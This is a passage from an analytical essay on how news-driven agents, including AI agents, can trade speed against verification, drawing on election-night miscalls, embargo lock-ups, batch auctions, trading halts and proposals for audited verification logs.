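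The same method could alert an agent when a false report it relied on is corrected. On 7 April 2025, an agent might have decided at 10:25 to buy shares at 11:00 because of the tariff headline. It could have recorded that the plan depended on Hassett's supposed remark, and its watch conditions would have included a White House denial or a withdrawal by CNBC or Reuters. The denial appeared by 10:38, in time for the agent to cancel the order. An agent that bought at 10:20 could have used the same record to find the shares it should consider selling.

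### Matching checks to actions

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a simple rule the company uses internally, which lets everyday low-risk actions run freely and stops riskier ones for review. Agents that act on news also have to allow for urgency, because stopping for review can be the most harmful choice. The table gives starting points, which an owner should adjust after measuring how long each check takes and how often it fails.

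| Action | Can it be undone? | Harm if the report is false | Urgency | Suggested checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a report for later use | Easily | Small | Low | Record the source and date on intake, and check for corrections before using it |
| Isolate one office laptop | Within minutes | Small | Seconds | Quick screen, then act while a parallel check runs, with a limit on how many laptops the agent can isolate |
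| Isolate a machine that runs hospital equipment | Not always | Severe | Minutes | Blocking check and approval by a person on call, with a backup machine made ready meanwhile |
| Make a small trade | Only at the new price | Limited by its size | Seconds | Quick blocking check of the source and date, with a cap on daily losses |
| Make a large trade | Only at the new price | Large | Seconds to minutes | Independent evidence before most of the order, with the order prepared in advance and perhaps a small part traded at once |
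| Publish an alert | No, since a correction may not reach every reader | Often large | Seconds | Blocking check of the exact claim, and narrower wording if only part of it is confirmed |
| Warn a town about a flood | Only partly | Moderate, but grows with repeated false alarms | Minutes | Alert the crews at once, and evacuate before confirmation if waiting would leave too little time |
| Pay a new bank account | Often not | Large | Hours | Hold the payment, contact the recipient through a known number and have a person approve it |
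| Delete files | Only with a backup | Large | Usually low | Test the backup, delay permanent deletion and check the reason again just before it |
| Book travel for next week | Until the cancellation deadline | Small | Days | Book now, record what the plan depends on and check again before the deadline |

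## Reducing the reward for being first

Owners can remove a check they have added, and they are most tempted to do so when rivals keep winning. A faster check may not remove that temptation. Suppose the first agent to act takes the whole gain of 10, and a one-second check works as well as the one-minute check in the earlier example. L is 20 and the report is 80% likely to be true. If both agents check, each earns 3.6 on average. An agent that skips the check while its rival runs it always comes first and earns 4.0 on average. If the rival skips the check, an agent that runs it never wins and still loses a little to false reports. Each owner therefore does better by removing the check, whatever the other does, but when both remove it, each earns nothing on average.

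The outcome changes if neither agent can act before a set time. Both then act at the same moment and split the gain.

| Agent | Rival | Agent's average, first takes everything | Agent's average, neither can act before a set time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the check | Skips the check | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Runs the check | Skips the check | −0.4 | 3.4 |
| Skips the check | Runs the check | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Runs the check | Runs the check | 3.6 | 3.6 |

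In the last column, running the check is better whatever the rival does. News organizations, governments and stock exchanges have tried versions of this arrangement.

### Lock-ups for official statistics

An embargo lets journalists see a text early if they agree not to publish before a set time. A lock-up enforces the embargo by keeping them in a closed room. *Locked-Up Journalists. Espionage Investigations. Constitutional Challenges* (Goodman, 2020) describes the windowless room that the US Labor Department built for this in 1988. Reporters usually had 30 minutes there with figures such as the monthly unemployment rate. Under rules from 2012, an official then flipped a "master switch" that sent out all their reports, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

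Reporters could read the figures and ask questions without falling behind their competitors. But the competition shifted to delivering the data. Some news organizations used the 30 minutes to format it for trading programs, and sold traders feeds that delivered it a fraction of a second after the release. In 2014 the department's inspector general called this an unfair advantage over people who had to wait for the government website.

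The pandemic closed the lock-up room in March 2020, which gave officials an unplanned trial before the department ended its lock-ups that June. In its notice of the closure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2020) reports that stories then appeared only slightly later than before, and in at least one case earlier. The bureau also describes the stories as accurate but gives no count of errors, and the department had reasons to want the room closed, including security and staffing. Even if the bureau is right, journalists can quickly read a table of figures in a familiar format, and they might need the half hour more for a long court ruling.

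CFJC Today's *Labor Department limits news outlets' use of embargoed data* reports that news organizations had objected to an earlier plan to restrict the lock-ups. They argued that it would favor high-frequency traders, whose programs can collect data from government websites before anyone else. The bureau accepted that some of these traders might keep an advantage, but said the department would no longer help create it. Closing the lock-up room made access more equal, but it also brought back the pressure to read fast.

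### Election night 2000

The 2000 US presidential election depended on Florida, where the television networks wrongly declared a winner twice in one night. ABC, Fox and NBC each had a decision desk, a team of analysts who decide when a result is safe to announce, and CNN and CBS shared one. All four desks used the same exit polls and vote counts from the Voter News Service, which the five networks owned with the Associated Press. The times below come from a hearing record of the U.S. Congress (2001).

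| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| From 7:49 pm | The networks call Florida for Al Gore |
| About 10 pm | They withdraw the call |
| 1:24 am | Volusia County traces an error to one precinct, where Gore's total is minus 16,022 |
| 2:08 am | The Voter News Service enters the county's faulty total |
| 2:16 to 2:20 am | Fox, CBS, NBC, CNN and ABC call Florida, and the presidency, for George W. Bush |
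| 2:37 am | AP warns that the margin is very narrow |
| About 4 am | The networks withdraw the second call |

The first mistake, which AP also made, came mainly from the exit polls and the model behind them. Konner's *The Case for Caution* reports that the poll in Tampa was off by 16 percentage points in Gore's favor. The Voter News Service also expected absentee ballots to make up 7.5% of the vote, but they made up 12% and favored Bush more than it had assumed.

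The second mistake came from bad counts. At 2:10 am the networks' screens showed Bush ahead by 51,433 votes with about 180,000 left to count, so Gore would have needed 63% of the rest. Bush's real lead was closer to 30,000 and about 359,000 votes remained, so Gore needed only about 54%. AP's own count put the lead at 30,513 at 2:16 and 15,359 at 2:22. Neither AP nor the Voter News Service called the race for Bush.

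CNN asked three outsiders, Joan Konner, James Risser and Ben Wattenberg, to investigate. They blamed excessive speed and competition, overconfidence in experts, and reliance on doubtful polls. Konner told Congress that the networks had built a "speed trap", in which every desk received the same data at the same time and rushed to interpret it first. The desk CNN shared with CBS called Florida for Bush without checking AP's count or the state's own returns.

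It is less certain that the networks copied each other. The Los Angeles Times' *TV News Badly Embarrassed by Bad Calls* reports that CNN called Florida a minute after its control room heard that MSNBC had. But Warren Mitofsky, who ran the CNN and CBS desk, says in Meyer's *Glitch led to 'Bush wins' call* that he would have made the call without hearing anyone else's decision. The faulty data made the call look safe, but the race to be first is the more likely reason that nobody spent six more minutes looking at AP's figures.

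Five matching calls probably looked like five confirmations to viewers. *The Voter News Service and the 2000 Election Night Calls* found that the networks had mostly failed to mention that they shared a source.

### What the networks changed

Konner, Risser and Wattenberg recommended that CNN:

- check every available source before calling a state, and pay for a second source of data
- base calls on counted votes and use exit polls only for analysis
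- wait until all the polls in a state have closed
- tell viewers where its information comes from

CNN accepted much of this but kept exit polls for states with a clear leader. It also decided not to call any state where the margin was below 1%, even after a full count. Its chairman, Tom Johnson, told Congress that these rules would have prevented both Florida calls and would have delayed calls in ten states by at least 30 minutes. CNN had correctly called 26 states from exit polls as soon as voting ended, so much of the delay would probably have prevented no errors.

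ABC had let its analysts follow other networks' calls because it thought the information might help. *How They Blew It* (Shepard, 2001) reports that after the 2000 election, ABC banned televisions from the decision room to shield its analysts from their rivals. A rival's call is useful evidence if the rival has its own data, but in 2000 it added almost nothing to what ABC's analysts already had.

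Telling staff to be careful had not been enough. Roger Ailes, the head of Fox News, testified that he had told his journalists that evening they would not lose their jobs for being late. Fox also required everyone on its desk to agree before a call. Fox was still the first network to call Florida for Bush. Requiring agreement was a weak safeguard because everyone was reading the same wrong numbers.

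The networks were more cautious in 2004. The American Journalism Review reported that analysts praised them for holding back, while one newspaper columnist complained that the evening was dull. The Voter News Service had closed the year before. By 2020, two separate groups were supplying vote data, and Sam Feist of CNN told viewers that they would act as a check on each other (CNN, 2020).

In 2020, Fox called Arizona early for Joe Biden, when Donald Trump needed about 61% of the remaining votes to win the state. Trump won 59% of them, so Fox was narrowly right. Axios' *How media decision desks declare history* (2024) notes that AP called the state a few hours later, while CNN, ABC, CBS and NBC waited until nine days after Election Day. Fox's call plainly did not force those networks to follow. Separate data, isolated analysts and the memory of the mistaken calls in 2000 could each explain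 this, and nobody can tell from one state which mattered most.

Caution can also delay a report without preventing an error. In 2012, NBC correctly declared Barack Obama the winner at 11:14 pm, and AP and the *New York Times* made the same call at 11:38 pm and 12:03 am, according to Poynter (2012).

Some outlets no longer compete to call elections first. NPR relied on AP for its calls in the November 2026 midterms, as Pratz (2026) explains in *How NPR makes race calls in the 2026 election*. NPR therefore had little to gain from hurrying, but it would repeat any mistake AP made.

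### Batch auctions

Stock exchanges normally process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When news raises the value of a share, offers to sell at the old price stay open for a moment. The first buyer to accept them takes the profit, even if the next buyer is only a millionth of a second behind.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fill them all at a single price. A trader who is one millisecond faster than the others would benefit only if the news arrived in the last millisecond of the interval, which would happen 1% of the time. If several traders wanted the same cheap shares, they would have to compete on price.

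They support the argument with measurements of two investments that track the same index of American shares, a futures contract in Chicago and a fund that trades in New York. When one price moves before the other, a fast trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. Firms spent heavily on speed, and the median duration of these gaps fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the typical profit the fastest trader could make from each gap hardly changed.

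Budish and colleagues also told the US futures regulator that, based on their theory, they expected batching to make markets deeper and less prone to very brief crashes. Critics worry about price discovery, the process by which trading brings new information into prices. Between auctions the price can't move, and traders who work hard to learn something first have to share the benefit with anyone who learns it before the auction closes. If auctions run every tenth of a second, the harm to ordinary investors seems tiny.

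The interval is also far too short for checking news. If one agent buys on a headline within a second and another spends ten seconds looking for the source, the first will trade about 90 auctions earlier. The auctions would have to be at least ten seconds apart to remove that advantage, but then the objection about price discovery becomes serious, because prices would also be slower to reflect every true report. The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran auctions every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading.

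### Exchange delays and trading halts

Some exchanges deliberately slow orders down. The American exchange IEX delays them by 350 microseconds, partly by sending them through 38 miles of coiled cable. The delay gives IEX time to update certain orders before a faster trader can exploit an old price, but it is too short to help an agent that needs seconds to check a report.

Delays are more controversial when they apply to only some traders. Another American exchange, Cboe EDGA, wanted to delay by up to four milliseconds any order that would trade against an existing offer, while letting the firm behind the offer change it at once. Opponents said firms would withdraw their offers just as investors tried to accept them, making the displayed prices less reliable. The Securities and Exchange Commission rejected the plan in 2020 because the exchange had not shown that the plan was fair.

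Trading halts last minutes, long enough for a useful check. When Nasdaq halted trading in United Airlines in 2008, the airline's denial appeared nine minutes later, and the shares resumed close to their earlier price. But most of the fall came before the halt. The halt also stopped people who knew the story was old from buying. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, informed buyers like these brought the price back up.

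A trading halt can itself start a race to sell. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early twice in the first four trading days, and the authorities dropped the rule. The regulator said investors had hurried to sell as prices approached the limit.

### Agents that ignore a shared delay

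One objection to any shared delay is that it helps whoever ignores it. In the first table, if both owners agree to wait for a check and one breaks the agreement, that owner earns 4.0 instead of 3.6.

The best solution is to give control of the delay to someone who isn't competing to be first. A trader can't ignore a batch auction, because the exchange fills no orders before it ends, and a reporter in the lock-up couldn't transmit before the official flicked the switch. But traders can move to an exchange that has no delay, so a regulator may have to apply the rule to all exchanges.

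Where nobody controls the gate, the members can exclude anyone who cheats. The Labor Department described its lock-up as "an opportunity, not a right". In the example, cheating gains 0.4 once, but if it ends the agreement, the cheater loses 3.6 on every later report. That should deter an owner who expects to be caught and to stay in business, but not someone who wants a single large profit.

Neither reply works well for an explosion or a rumour, because no one can embargo it. An outsider to the agreement can act while the members wait. The members can still limit the outsider's reward if their agents don't treat the early report, or the price move that follows, as confirmation.

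### Believable rules for AI agents

Shahanaghi's proof that commitment removes errors depends on readers believing the commitment. Some decision desks already publish a standard. ABC requires 99.5% certainty, or one error in 200, according to ABC7 New York's *How ABC News makes its Election Day projections*. The Voter News Service used the same figure in 2000, but Konner points out that its real risk of error was far higher because the calculation left out mistakes such as faulty counts. An outsider would also need to check roughly 2,000 calls to tell a 0.5% error rate from a 1% rate.

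A promise about procedure is easier to check. An agent's owner might promise that the agent will send no alert until it has confirmed the exact claim with the organization concerned, or with two sources that don't share an origin. None of the work on elections, lock-ups or batch auctions described here proposes such a promise for AI agents, so what follows is inference. Batch auctions and halts can be applied to agents without that inference, since an exchange would treat an agent's orders like anyone else's.

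The promise needs a log that the owner can't rewrite later. The software could send an outside party a digital fingerprint of the log every minute. This short code reveals nothing about the log's contents but no longer matches if anyone changes them.

An auditor could then inspect a sample of the agent's actions. If the agent skipped 5% of its checks, reviewing 60 randomly chosen actions would give a 95% chance of finding at least one skipped check. The auditor should look hardest at reports where a rival was close, and could plant false reports to test whether the checks work.

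Breaking a promise must also carry a penalty. In the one-second example, skipping the check gains about 0.4 per report. If auditors catch one in 50 skipped checks, the penalty must exceed about 21 to make skipping unprofitable.

Liability for errors instead makes the owner pay for losses that now fall on other people. If it raised L from 20 to 23, the owner would do better to run the one-second check than to skip it, whatever the rival did. For a one-minute check, L would have to reach about 27.

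### Ranking agents by accuracy and speed

Konner complains that television critics rank the networks like racehorses on election night, but Risser told Congress that very few viewers know which network was first. If so, part of the reward for speed came from critics and colleagues, and critics could reduce that part by ranking the networks differently. This would not work for traders, because their reward for speed is money.

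Ranking AI agents by accuracy alone would favor those that act only on easy reports. AP says it was 99.9% accurate in calling US races in 2020 (Ballotpedia, *How do major media outlets declare winners?*, 2024), but most races are not close. A fairer test would give every agent the same reports, including some that are false and some that are true but surprising. It would add the gain from each true report the agent acts on, reduced for delay, and subtract L for each false alarm. Ignoring a true report would earn nothing.

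The ranking could also treat all alerts sent within the same 30-second interval as tied, much as batch auctions treat orders. An agent could then spend 20 seconds on a check without falling behind, provided it received the news early in the interval. The right interval depends on the customers. Thirty seconds is probably harmless to newspaper readers but much too long for traders, who might reasonably ignore the ranking and buy the fastest agent.
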